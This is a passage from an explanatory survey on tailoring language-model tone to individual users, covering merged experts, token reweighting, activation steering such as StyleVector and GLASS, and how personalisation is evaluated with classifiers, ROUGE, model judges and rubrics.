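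The main baseline was a single model trained on all eight combinations of preferences, which were written in the prompt. GPT-4 and 24 crowdworkers compared the models' answers to 50 prompts, judging each dimension separately. The table gives the merged model's win rates, excluding ties.

| Merged model compared with | GPT-4 as judge | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, no preferences | 59.9% | 60.6% |
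| Ordinary RLHF | 54.9% | 55.0% |
| Untrained model, preferences in the prompt | 55.0% | 62.5% |
| Single model trained on all combinations | 53.0% | 43.8% |

The crowdworkers preferred the single trained model to the merged one, the reverse of GPT-4's ranking. Jang and colleagues also used these 50 prompts to decide when to stop training, which may have slightly inflated the results for all the trained models.

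Merging has a clearer advantage in how much training it needs. Covering all $2^n$ combinations of $n$ two-sided dimensions takes only $2n$ experts, so with ten dimensions, 20 experts would cover 1,024 kinds of user. To add sassy and sarcastic tones, Jang and colleagues trained only two more experts, whereas they had to retrain the single model on 16 combinations. GPT-4 preferred the merged models in 59% of the comparisons that followed.

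#### What happens when the experts are opposed?

None of Jang and colleagues' eight users merged the friendly expert with the unfriendly one, since each took only one side. To see what such a merger would produce, suppose there is one expert for Anna and one for Ben. For small changes in the weights, the logarithm of each text's probability changes roughly in proportion. Averaging the weights then resembles averaging these logarithms, and the formula for the ideal model gives

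$$\pi_\lambda(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda\,r_{\text{Anna}}(x,y) + (1-\lambda)\,r_{\text{Ben}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

If Ben's rewards are the exact reverse of Anna's, they cancel at λ = 0.5, and the merged model is the same as the reference model, with no effect left from the preference training. The next table shows how often the merged model would write a positive review if the reference model does so half the time and each user has a reward gap of 2.2.

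| Weight on Anna's expert (λ) | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | almost 100% |
| 0.6 | 61% | 98.8% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 39% | 1.2% |
| 0 | 10% | almost 0% |

With lightly trained experts, λ works like a dial. With strongly trained ones it works more like a switch, and a small error in λ would give Ben the wrong kind of review nearly every time. (Strong training also moves the weights further, so the approximation becomes less reliable.)

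The closest experiment is by Rame and colleagues, who worked with images. They trained a model to find described objects in pictures, then made separate experts for small, medium and large objects. Training for small objects made the model worse at large ones. Averaging the experts equally returned performance to about its original level.

A merged model can satisfy Rame and colleagues' hypothesis and be Pareto optimal, the usual standard for a good trade-off, yet still be useless to both readers, as it is for Anna and Ben. At λ = 0.5, Anna gets what she wants 50% of the time, which is exactly the average of 90% and 10%, so the hypothesis holds. The merged model is also Pareto optimal because no other mixture would be better for one of them without being worse for the other.

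As with max-min training, the outcome changes if both users can tolerate a balanced review. Suppose Anna's rewards for glowing, balanced and scathing reviews are 2.2, 1.5 and 0, and Ben's are 0, 1.5 and 2.2. The averages are 1.1, 1.5 and 1.1, so the merger favours balanced reviews. If the reference model writes all three equally often, the merged model would write balanced reviews 43% of the time with β = 1 and over 96% of the time with β = 0.1. This would be a real compromise, though the system could instead set λ to 1 for Anna and 0 for Ben.

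Merging makes more sense for one person's compatible preferences, such as Ben's taste for negative, short, blunt reviews, but it still dilutes them. Under the same approximation, merging three experts at equal weights divides each reward by three, which would reduce Ben's share of negative reviews from 90% to 68%. This may be one reason the win rates in *Personalized Soups* are fairly low. Developers could compensate by training each expert with a smaller β.

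### Comparing the designs

If users differ only in the sentiment they prefer, one number per user is enough, and any of these designs can store it. The designs differ more in what they need from a new user and in whether developers must know in advance that sentiment matters.

| Design | Data needed per user | Stored for each user | Newcomers | Dimensions fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
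| P-RLHF | Enough choices to train an embedding, or a written description | About 41,000 numbers, or one weight per shared vector | Generic embedding until further training; a description helps at once | No |
| VPL | 2–8 labelled pairs in the language tests | A short vector | The encoder reads their choices, with no retraining | No, but newcomers must resemble the training users |
| MRM | A few labelled pairs; about three conversations on PRISM | Two weights | One or a few gradient steps on their weights | Only the number of base rewards |
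| P-GenRM | Some past choices; stated preferences are optional | The choices themselves | The model writes a persona and borrows from similar users | No |
| Merged experts | A stated preference, or some examples for choosing λ | The mixing weights | Immediate, if a suitable expert exists | Yes; each new preference needs a new expert |

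## Can tone be adjusted for each user without retraining the model?

P-RLHF, VPL, MRM, P-GenRM and merged experts require developers to train something. But most language models can already write both warmly and drily, so a developer may not need to change a model's weights to suit Anna. The simplest alternative is an instruction in the prompt. Other methods change the probability of each next token (a word or word-piece), or the model's internal activations while it writes.

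### Instructions and examples in the prompt

A user can ask for a dry tone at the start of each conversation, or the application can store the request and insert it automatically. ChatGPT's controls for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji let users adjust tone without writing instructions, but they offer only a few coarse settings. Stored instructions can also conflict. If an application passes on both a menu setting for more warmth and the note "be dry with me", the model receives opposite requests with no numerical weights to set how much each should count.

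In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) add that models can lose track of instructions over long conversations. Many people also struggle to put their preferences into words, as Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steerable Chatbots*.

The prompt can contain examples instead. In FSPO's Reviews test, adding eight of a simulated user's labelled pairs to the prompt raised an untrained model's win rate from 50% to 69%. For writing in the user's name, the examples are the user's own texts. A search program usually picks the ones closest in topic to the new request, which may not be the most typical of the user's style.

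*Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a writer on parenting who needed a headline about keeping teenagers safe online. The search program's top result, "Internet Predators: Parents, Monitor Your Children!", was on the right topic. The writer's most typical headlines had a colon followed by practical advice, as in "The Anxiety of Hiring a Nanny: Tips for the Screening Process".

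### Changing the next-token probabilities

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Drift*, use prompts to work out what a user likes. They take a small language model and compare how probable a text is under two prompts, a plain one ("You are an AI assistant") and one with an added attribute ("You are an emotional AI assistant"). The score for attribute $i$ is

$$r_i(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi(y|x,s_i)}{\pi(y|x,s_0)}$$

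where $s_0$ is the plain prompt and $s_i$ the modified one. A text that becomes more probable when the prompt asks for emotion gets a positive score for "emotional". Nobody has to collect labels for the attribute or train a model to recognise it.

The method then scores the texts in a user's past preference pairs. For each attribute, it subtracts the rejected text's score from the preferred text's and adds up the differences over all pairs. The user's weights $p_i$ are the totals, rescaled so that their squares sum to one. For example, if Ben's totals are −8 for "cheerful" and 6 for "concise", his weights are −0.8 and 0.6.

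When the large model writes for Ben, the system multiplies the probability of each possible next token $w$ by a factor for each attribute, and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

$$\tilde\pi(w) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{LLM}}(w)\prod_i \left(\frac{\pi(w|s_i)}{\pi(w|s_0)}\right)^{p_i/\beta}$$

This has the same form as the formula for the ideal model under a KL penalty, but it applies to one token at a time. Suppose the large model gives "superb" a probability of 60% and "dull" 40% after "The film is". In the small model, the cheerful prompt makes "superb" 1.5 times as probable as the plain prompt does, and "dull" half as probable. If the "concise" prompt affects neither word, Ben's weight of −0.8 changes the large model's probabilities to 38% for "superb" and 62% for "dull" with β = 1, and to 21% and 79% with β = 0.5.

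The rescaling makes the weights equally strong however weak the evidence is. If Ben's choices had nearly cancelled out, giving totals of −0.08 and 0.06, he would get the same weights. A developer could fix this by using a larger β for users whose choices are few or inconsistent.

Kim and colleagues started with 41 attributes and kept the seven with the largest weights, positive or negative. The small model then processes eight prompts for every token, which takes extra computation but no training. For one PRISM participant, 50 labelled pairs were enough to predict 70% of held-out choices, better than a conventional reward model trained on 500 examples. The PRISM tests covered only six people, chosen because each had supplied more than 50 pairs, whereas the average participant supplied 19.5.

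Predicting a user's choices doesn't show that new text suits that user. Kim and colleagues could not ask the PRISM participants to judge new text, so they also created simulated users, whose choices GPT-4 labelled. They trained a separate reward model on thousands of pairs for each simulated user and used it to grade the output. They report that Drift beat conventional preference training with only 50 to 100 examples per user.

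### How activation steering works

As a language model reads or writes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to these activations to push the text towards a trait. To make a steering vector for warmth, a developer would proceed as follows:

1. Collect warm texts and blunt texts, ideally answers to the same questions.
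2. Have the model read them, and record the activations at a chosen layer.
3. Average the activations for each group, and subtract the blunt average from the warm one.
4. When the model writes for a user, add the result to the activations at that layer, multiplied by a strength α.

In symbols, with $\bar h$ for an average and $h$ for the activations at the current token,

$$v = \bar h_{\text{warm}} - \bar h_{\text{blunt}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

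Suppose a layer has only two numbers, where the first tracks warmth and the second tracks topic. If warm texts average (3, 5) and blunt ones average (1, 5), the vector is the difference, (2, 0). Adding it with α = 0.5 changes activations of (1.5, 4) to (2.5, 4), which represents a warmer tone on the same topic. With α = −0.5, they become (0.5, 4), which represents a blunter tone.

The same vector can therefore serve users with opposite tastes, and the system needs to store only one number, α, for each user. But the vector contains every average difference between the two groups of texts. If the warm texts are also longer, steering towards warmth may produce longer answers.

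### Building a vector from a user's own writing

Anna's taste in writing may not fit any ready-made trait. Zhang and colleagues' StyleVector method compares her own texts with generic ones. For each of her past texts, a general chatbot (GPT-3.5 in the main experiments) answers the same request. If Anna reviewed a kettle, the chatbot reviews the same kettle. The program then runs both versions through the model that will write for her and records the model's activations at the last token of each. The average difference between the paired activations is Anna's style vector.

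The experiments used Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023. Each user's steering vector holds 4,096 numbers and takes up about 0.01 MB. LoRA, the usual way of training a model for one user, stores a small set of extra weights, which took up 17 MB per user. For product reviews, preparing a user's vector took 12 seconds, compared with 62 seconds to train the LoRA weights. Putting the user's past texts in the prompt was faster to set up than either, and each review then took 8 seconds to generate, compared with 12 with steering. Steering was faster for headlines, where users had much longer histories.

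The table shows how closely each method's output matched what the user wrote. ROUGE-L scores two texts from 0 to 1, based on the longest sequence of words they share in the same order.

| Task | No personalisation | Retrieved texts in prompt | LoRA | StyleVector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 0.138 | 0.139 | 0.136 | 0.145 |
| Reddit posts | 0.130 | 0.126 | 0.130 | 0.136 |
| Abstracts | 0.206 | 0.204 | 0.204 | 0.206 |
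| News headlines | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Titles of papers | 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.110 | 0.137 |
| Rephrased tweets | 0.251 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.283 |

StyleVector scored on average about 8% higher than the unpersonalised model, but most of that gain came from the title and tweet tasks. On the other four tasks, the average gain was about 3%. Retrieved texts and LoRA often made no difference or lowered the score, so they were weak baselines for StyleVector to beat.

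It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from matching the individual user. Because the generic texts come from a chatbot, the vector also captures general differences between human and chatbot writing. Zhang and colleagues show that a simple classifier can tell a user's texts from the generated ones by their activations at any layer, but this could be possible even if all users wrote alike, as long as they wrote differently from GPT-3.5.

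The vectors seem to contain some individual habits. When the researchers clustered the vectors, the users in one cluster tended to begin headlines with a number and end them with a note in brackets. For the writer on parenting, the steered model produced "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents", which uses a colon and offers advice, as the writer's own headlines usually do. Steering each user's output with another user's vector would show how much these habits contribute to the scores.

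#### Who decides whether the review is positive?

In the product-review task, the prompt includes a description of the product and the user's star rating and one-line summary. The model therefore doesn't have to infer whether the user liked the product, which suits the task of writing a review in that user's name.

Because the model is given the user's rating, the scores show little about sentiment. The chatbot that writes the generic reviews is also given the rating, so the subtraction should remove most of the sentiment that the rating explains. But if Anna's two-star reviews are harsher than the chatbot's, her vector will contain that extra harshness and push future drafts the same way. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the model without the rating, so their results don't show whether it would write too favourably for someone who disliked the product.

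### Different vectors for different situations

People write differently in different situations, so a single steering vector would blend a user's formal emails with their casual posts. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GLASS, which gives each user one global vector for general habits and several local vectors for particular kinds of request.

The global vector depends on a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ordinary activations mix style and content, but ideally some of these features respond to style and others to content. GLASS averages the features over every token the user has written and converts the average back into a vector.

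The local vectors take more steps:

1. Sort the user's past requests into clusters by the words they contain.
2. Set aside some of the texts in each cluster as targets, and find which of the user's other texts are the most useful examples for reproducing them.
3. Record the model's activations as it reads a target text after those examples.
4. Have the model answer the same request after examples from other users, and record its activations for that answer.
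5. Average the differences over the cluster's targets, leaving out any for which the user's own examples helped no more than other people's.

For each new request, the system finds the closest cluster, then adds the global vector and that cluster's local vector at different layers. Preparing both kinds of vector took about 30 seconds per user, compared with 140 seconds for LoRA.

Chen and colleagues tested GLASS with Llama 3 8B on 200 users. They also used GPT-5 to rate how well the output fitted each user, based on that user's history, from 1 (generic or unrelated) to 5 (strongly aligned with the user).

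| Method | Reviews, ROUGE-L | Reviews, GPT-5 rating | Titles, ROUGE-L | Titles, GPT-5 rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.073 | 1.10 | 0.388 | 1.13 |
| Random past texts in prompt | 0.061 | 1.16 | 0.138 | 1.27 |
| Retrieved past texts in prompt | 0.066 | 1.31 | 0.194 | 1.47 |
| Weights trained for each user | 0.125 | 1.98 | 0.390 | 2.01 |
| StyleVector | 0.121 | 1.98 | 0.394 | 2.02 |
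| GLASS | 0.129 | 2.13 | 0.430 | 2.16 |

GLASS did best in all four columns, but its rating of about 2 out of 5 is low. GPT-5 apparently judged the output to be closer to generic text than to the user's own writing.

The prompting results look suspicious. Adding examples of the user's titles cut the overlap from 0.388 to 0.138, which suggests that the model often did something other than write a title, such as continue the list of examples. A stronger model would probably not make this mistake, so although steering beat prompting here, the table doesn't show that it would beat prompts that work well.

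In a separate test on news headlines, the global vector contributed more than the local ones. Removing the local vectors lowered ROUGE-L from 0.164 to 0.155, while removing the global vector lowered it to 0.138, not far above the unpersonalised model's 0.131.

GLASS also did nearly as well with one past headline per user (0.158) as with five, so a single example produced more than four-fifths of the gain. One headline may be enough to reveal a writer's habits, but it seems at least as likely that much of the gain comes from making headlines more like human ones in general. GLASS compares the user's real text with text the model generates, so its local vectors, like StyleVector's, include the difference between human and machine writing. The global vector involves no subtraction, so it contains whatever the user's texts share with everyone else's.

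### Do readers notice the change in tone?

Earlier studies of steering had evaluated its effects using automatic classifiers or a few sample texts. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) asked 190 native English speakers to judge the results. The researchers built vectors for six emotions from labelled Reddit comments and added them to every layer of a version of Llama 3 8B at eight strengths, from 0 to 0.35. Each participant read 48 answers to one prompt and rated each from 0 to 7 on how strongly it expressed each emotion and how comprehensible it was.

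| Emotion the vector targets | Perceived intensity, no steering | Perceived intensity, strength 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Readers clearly noticed the change for every emotion except surprise. But for most emotions, the texts started to become harder to understand at strengths between 0.15 and 0.2, so the large increases in the table come from less comprehensible texts. Joy peaked at 4.63 at a strength of 0.3 and then declined.

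According to the paper's abstract, the effects were strongest for disgust and fear, with effect sizes of 0.616 and 0.540 on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures measure how much readers' ratings depended on which emotion the researchers had steered towards. The effect sizes for increasing the steering strength were smaller, at 0.291 for disgust and 0.113 for fear.

This model's unsteered text scored higher for joy than for any other emotion, so its default tone was somewhat cheerful. For a user who wants a dry assistant, the model may need steering or an instruction just to reach a neutral tone.

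Steering also had side effects that the automatic classifier largely missed. Readers found that text steered towards anger expressed more disgust and sadness too. Steering towards bluntness might similarly make text seem hostile, and a classifier that measures only bluntness wouldn't detect the hostility.

Diallo and colleagues describe style as a filter that leaves content unchanged, but some of their prompts asked for opinions, such as a comment on a customer's review of a business. Adding disgust to that comment probably makes it more negative about the business, changing its sentiment as well as its tone. Participants rated comprehensibility but not whether the content had stayed the same. Whether a warmer tone makes answers less accurate is a separate question.

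Readers also differed widely from one another, which the averages don't show. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the reliability of a single reader's ratings was between 0.24 and 0.43 for five of the emotions, and 0.05 for surprise. Averaging over ten readers raised it to between 0.71 and 0.87 for the five. An average is enough to show that steering works, but it predicts poorly what Anna will perceive. A steering strength that seems warm to her might seem gushing to somebody else, so each user would need their own setting.

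### Letting users set the strength

Bo and colleagues built three chatbots that each set the strength differently. With the first, the user moves a slider between −100 and 100. The second asks the user to choose between pairs of answers before the conversation starts. The third adjusts the strength during the conversation, based on whether the user sounds satisfied.

The second chatbot works much like an eye test. Suppose it is setting warmth and starts with two answers, written at strengths of −60 and 60. If Anna slightly prefers the warmer answer, the lower strength moves halfway towards the higher one, to 0. If she then slightly prefers the answer at 0 to the one at 60, the higher strength moves to 30. Once the two answers seem about equal to her, the chatbot uses the average, 15.

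The user study had 14 participants and used Gemma 2 9B, a 2024 model. It tested preferences about content rather than tone: cheap or luxurious gifts, touristy or "hipster" holidays, Asian or American restaurants, and recipes for children or adults. Participants rated their preferences beforehand. They also used a fourth chatbot, which they could influence only by typing. The researchers scored each answer by its similarity to two sets of Yelp reviews, such as reviews of cheap places and reviews of expensive ones. For each chatbot, the table gives the answers' correlation with the steering strength and with the user's stated preference.

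| Chatbot | Strength and answers | Preference and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Slider | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Choosing between pairs | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| Learning from messages | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Typing only | no steering | 0.11 |

Across the three steered chatbots, answers had a correlation of 0.44 with users' preferences, four times as high as with typing alone. But in the chatbot that matched preferences best, steering had no measurable relation to the answers. Participants may have corrected that chatbot themselves. One participant wanted luxurious gifts, but the pairs led to a steering strength of −75, which meant cheap ones. The participant kept typing requests for designer options until the chatbot provided them.

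Bo and colleagues tested five small models, without users, by combining steering with prompts that stated a preference about cost. The prompts significantly changed the answers of only one model, Gemma 2 9B, so the researchers chose it for the user study. With the other four, a user whose steering strength was set wrongly might have struggled to correct it by typing a prompt.

Participants weren't significantly more satisfied with any of the steered chatbots than with typing alone, and they didn't feel more in control, but they expected the steered chatbots to remember their preferences better. Every participant's favourite was a steered chatbot. Six chose the slider, five chose the one that learned from messages and three chose the pairs. Bo and colleagues found that participants were more satisfied with their favourite than with typing alone. This comparison is biased towards steering,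 because the best of three ratings tends to beat a single rating even if all the chatbots are equally good. Bo and colleagues also describe their typing-only chatbot as a fairly weak baseline, since it offered no help with writing prompts.

The interviews may be more useful for designing a control for tone. Some participants liked moving the slider themselves, while others preferred to let the chatbot adapt. One found the displayed estimate of their preference "judgy", and another pointed out that a user may interpret a number on the slider differently from how the model uses it. Choosing between sample answers avoids that problem because the user doesn't have to interpret a number.

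### Which preferences can steering express, and how many at once?

Subbiah and colleagues tested 36 stylistic preferences, including formality, sarcasm, emoji, rhyme and a "sharply critical" manner, on two models from 2024, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model answered general questions twice, once under instructions to show a trait and once to avoid it. The difference in average activations between the two sets of answers gave the vector for that trait. They then looked for the vector strength that expressed the trait most clearly while keeping coherence at 75 or more out of 100, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini.

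Formal tone, informal tone, bullet points and rhetorical questions were among the ten easiest traits to steer in both models, while rhyme, screenplay format and tweet style were among the ten hardest. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for traits that run through a whole text and often appear without steering. Rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines, but steering acts equally on every token. If this explanation is right, warmth and dryness should be good candidates for steering, since they can affect almost any sentence.

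Vectors that worked on general questions often worked less well when the models summarised documents or wrote emails. Many traits became much weaker, especially in summaries, though the tweet style became stronger. Some of this change may come from the scoring, because a different model, GPT-4o, scored the summaries and emails on a different scale. Still, a developer who tunes Anna's warmth vector on casual questions should also check it on the emails she wants to send.

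#### Combining several vectors

Ben might want an assistant that is blunt, informal and brief, which would take three vectors. Subbiah and colleagues first tried combining two vectors, using the general questions. The table shows how strongly the text expressed the two traits on average and how coherent it was, both out of 100.

| Method of combining | Qwen, traits | Qwen, coherence | Llama, traits | Llama, coherence |
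|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the overlap, then add | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Apply each at its own layer | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Average the tuned vectors | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Average at equal length, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Average at equal length, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

Every method weakened the traits by 16 to 40 points compared with steering for one trait at a time. Only the methods that first scaled the vectors to equal length kept the text coherent in both models. With four vectors, most methods produced text that expressed the traits weakly or not at all in the summary and email tasks.

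Part of this decline comes from averaging, which dilutes each trait, as it does with merged experts. With four vectors of equal length and a fixed overall strength, each trait gets only a quarter of the push. If the vectors point in unrelated directions, the total push shrinks to half its original size. This would explain why coherence improved as Subbiah and colleagues added more vectors. They suggest raising the strength to compensate, but the right amount would depend on the number of traits and would need tuning each time.

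The experiments didn't compare steering with a prompt that asks for the same four traits. A user can write "be blunt, informal and brief" in one sentence, and current models are much better at following such instructions than the small ones tested. Prompting also works with any chatbot, whereas steering requires access to the model's activations, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

Steering's main advantage is that its strength is a number, so a user can make an assistant slightly warmer without having to put the change into words. One of Bo and colleagues' participants described setting one quality with the slider and asking for everything else in the conversation, which is a sensible way to combine steering with prompting.

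## How do researchers measure whether a text suits a particular user?

The most direct way to test whether a text suits a user is to show it to them beside another one and ask which they prefer. This is slow and expensive, so most experiments use a substitute: a sentiment score, a prediction of the user's choices, overlap with the user's own writing, a language model's evaluation or a checklist of the user's requirements. Results on any of these measures can improve without the user liking the texts more.

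### Sentiment scores

A sentiment classifier outputs the probability that a text is positive. Researchers can use that probability as the score for Anna, who prefers positive text, and one minus it as the score for Ben, who prefers negative text. This is an easy way to check whether a model shifts its text in the right direction for each user.

The score doesn't measure the text's quality. The word "terrible" repeated forty times would probably get an almost perfect score for Ben. More extreme text also scores higher, even when it is further from what the user wants. Suppose Ben likes reviews that the classifier rates as 20% likely to be positive. A review rated 1% scores 0.99 for him and one rated 25% scores only 0.75, although the second is much closer to his taste. Distance from his preferred level would be a fairer measure, but the experimenter would first have to find out what that level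 is.

When the same classifier labels the training pairs and grades the outputs, as in the IMDb experiment, the grades also reward a model for learning that classifier's mistakes. Grading with a different classifier reduces this problem, and human readers can catch side effects that classifiers miss, as in Diallo and colleagues' study of steering.

### Predictions of the user's choices

To test a personalised reward model, researchers hold back some of a user's preference pairs and count how often the model gives the preferred response the higher score. Random guessing is right 50% of the time. Even a perfect model of the user's taste would score below 100%, because people are inconsistent. If a user picks the positive review 90% of the time, the model can predict only 90% of those choices.

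When the pairs come from a real person, this is good evidence about that person's taste, but it only tests whether the model can rank existing texts two at a time. *RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 reward models on a wide range of preferences. The best model chose correctly in 69.97% of pairs, but picked the best response from a larger set only 49.27% of the time. Picking the best of four responses, for example, requires three correct comparisons, which a model with 70% accuracy on pairs would manage only 34% of the time if its errors were independent.

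### Overlap with what the user wrote

LaMP and LongLaMP are public benchmarks from 2024 that test a model against what real users wrote or chose. LaMP gives the model some of a user's history and a short task, such as tagging a film as the user would, predicting the user's star rating for a product, or rephrasing a tweet in the user's style. *Personalize Your LLM* (Zhang, Adila and colleagues, 2025) scores the tags by accuracy, the ratings by their average error, and the tweets by ROUGE, which measures shared words. LongLaMP asks for longer texts, including whole product reviews.

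ROUGE is a poor measure of sentiment. Suppose Ben wrote "The leads are wooden and the ending is not worth the wait", and two models try to reproduce his review.

| Model's text | Same opinion as Ben? | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| "The leads are superb and the ending is worth the wait" | No | 0.87 |
| "Stiff acting, and a finale that wastes your evening" | Yes | 0.10 |

The rave shares ten words with Ben's review in the same order, while the harsh review shares only "and". Over hundreds of reviews, overlap can still show that a model has picked up users' habits of length, vocabulary and phrasing. This helps researchers judge drafts written in Ben's name, but it doesn't tell them what he likes to read.

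The prompt in LongLaMP's review task also reveals the sentiment, because it includes the user's star rating and summary, as in the StyleVector experiments. *PrefReward* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the user's history adds to this. With Llama 2 7B, a model given no other information about the user scored 0.314 on ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, while the best personalised method scored 0.316. The gap was wider with a version of Gemma 2B trained on examples of the task (0.260 against 0.339), so using the history can improve scores on this benchmark.

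A method can score higher without fitting each person better. Zhang, Adila and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activations on LaMP tasks and found that one adjustment computed from a group's pooled data scored higher than a separate adjustment for each user.

*HyperTrace* (2026) makes similarity scores more informative by comparing a new text with both the response the user chose and the ones they rejected. The score is higher if the new text is closer to the chosen response. Words that appear in all the responses have little effect on the score, for example if they all mention a film's title and its lead actors.

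### Language models as judges

A model judge reads a request, two responses and a description of the user, then picks the response that would suit the user better. A method's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. To measure FSPO's win rates, Singh and colleagues added the user's description to the judging prompt from AlpacaEval, a general test of chatbots. A judge is more useful than ROUGE for sentiment and tone because it can identify a scathing review whatever words the review uses.

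A single win rate mixes personal fit with general quality. *Less Is Personal* (2026) distinguishes the two in its human evaluation by asking separate questions about faithfulness to the task, consistency with the user's style, and overall preference. A model judge could answer the same questions.

Judges can also favour a response for reasons unrelated to the user. Models tend to prefer their own writing, so *HyperTrace* uses a judge from a different company than the model it tests. Judges may also favour longer answers. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gave seven assistants a profile of each user. The more an assistant shortened its answers after receiving the profile, the less often the judge preferred them (a correlation of 0.96), though the shorter answers may have been worse.

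#### Order bias

A judge may favour the first or the last response it reads. In a pilot test, Hong and colleagues found that reversing the order changed 9.3% of verdicts.

The simplest precaution is to shuffle the order of the two responses at random, as Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) do in *Personalized RewardBench*. The bias then favours neither method on average, but individual verdicts remain unreliable. Hong and colleagues instead run the judge on both orders and average its estimates. Suppose the judge gives response A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first and a 40% chance when B comes first. The average is then 55%.

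Researchers can also discard any pair whose verdict changes with the order in which the two texts are shown, as Singh and colleagues did when they labelled FSPO's training data. This is sensible for training, but it exaggerates differences in a test. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs and prefers the new method in 50 and the baseline in 30, regardless of order, but its verdict flips in the other 20. Counting each flip as half a win gives the new method a 60% win rate. Discarding the flips gives it 50 out of 80, or 62.5%, because the discarded pairs were the close ones.

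#### How well do judges predict one person's choices?

Hong and colleagues tested how well 18 general-purpose models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, could predict 800 choices that real users of a Chinese AI assistant made between pairs of responses. In a quarter of the pairs, the preferred response stood out by adapting to the user's preferred style. The researchers also trained a judge on real users' preferences and had ten annotators make the same predictions without seeing any profile.

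| Judge | All pairs | Style pairs |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, no profile | 55–65% | 54% on average |
| General-purpose models, with profile | 59–67% | 64% on average |
| Trained judge, no profile | 77% | 62% |
| Trained judge, with profile | 82% | 76% |
| Human annotators, no profile | 83% | 81% |

Without a profile, the general-purpose models did little better than guessing on style. The profile improved their style results, even though it contained only broad facts, such as age group, region, education and how often the user gave negative feedback. With it, the best of them still got only 71% of style choices right.

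The annotators knew nothing about the users, yet predicted 81% of their style choices, so most of those choices probably reflected tastes that many people share. A judge could therefore do well on this test and still misjudge somebody with unusual tastes, such as Ben.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested older models more directly on individual differences. Thirty-two trained annotators compared chatbot answers for helpfulness or harmlessness, and could choose "neutral". Models then predicted each annotator's verdicts, with or without examples of that person's earlier ones.

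| Information given to the model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None about the annotator | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| The annotator's past judgements, average of all settings | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| Recommended setting: eight past judgements with the annotator's spoken reasons | 58.1% | 55.8% |

The models did three to four points better with the annotator's own examples than with other people's, so they did learn something about the individual. But on average they did no better than a rule that always predicts the person's most frequent verdict (the difference was not significant on either task). On comparisons where an annotator disagreed with the majority, the models were right 37% of the time on one task and 36% on the other. He and colleagues point out that always predicting the majority view would score zero on these comparisons. But random guessing among the three options would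 score 33%, almost as high as the models.

Annotators chose "neutral" in 44% of the harmlessness comparisons and 31% of the helpfulness ones. Annotators who often chose "neutral" were harder to predict, especially on helpfulness. A judge that has to name a winner therefore records many preferences that the user doesn't have, which is a reason to allow ties. He et al. also didn't ask annotators to repeat their judgements later, so nobody knows the highest accuracy a predictor could have reached.

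Some validation studies report much higher agreement because they test something easier. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), a judge agreed with the majority of human annotators in 90% of cases. The annotators were computer science students who read the same profiles as the judge, so the figure shows that the judge interprets a profile as other people do, but not that the person described would agree with the judge.

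*Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared a model's ratings of podcast episodes, based on user profiles, with ratings from the 47 users themselves. For 17% of the episodes, the model rated the episode as matching the user's interests but the user disagreed. Interests are presumably easier to infer from a listening history than a taste for dry prose is, so models that judge tone may make more of these errors.

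### Checklists of what the user wants

A rubric lists what a user wants from a response, and a judge scores the response on each item. One user's rubric for film reviews might list "condemns the film", "names specific faults" and "under 100 words". The item scores show which requirements a review missed. But they cover only what the rubric lists, so if the user hates sarcasm and the rubric doesn't mention it, a sarcastic review can get full marks. Zhang and colleagues used three models as judges in one test of P-GenRM, which makes the score less dependent on any one model.

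#### Personalized RewardBench

Ma and colleagues used rubrics to build a benchmark for reward models. It contains 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user in an existing dataset, LaMP-QA, which also supplies each user's rubric and earlier questions. For each question, they instructed Gemini 3 Flash to write a "chosen" answer that met the rubric and a "rejected" one that avoided it.

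Five annotators divided up the answers and rated each from 1 to 5. If they found a problem, the model rewrote the answer using their comments. The table shows the range of average ratings across the three subject areas.

| Quality | Chosen answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
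| Fit to the user's rubric | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

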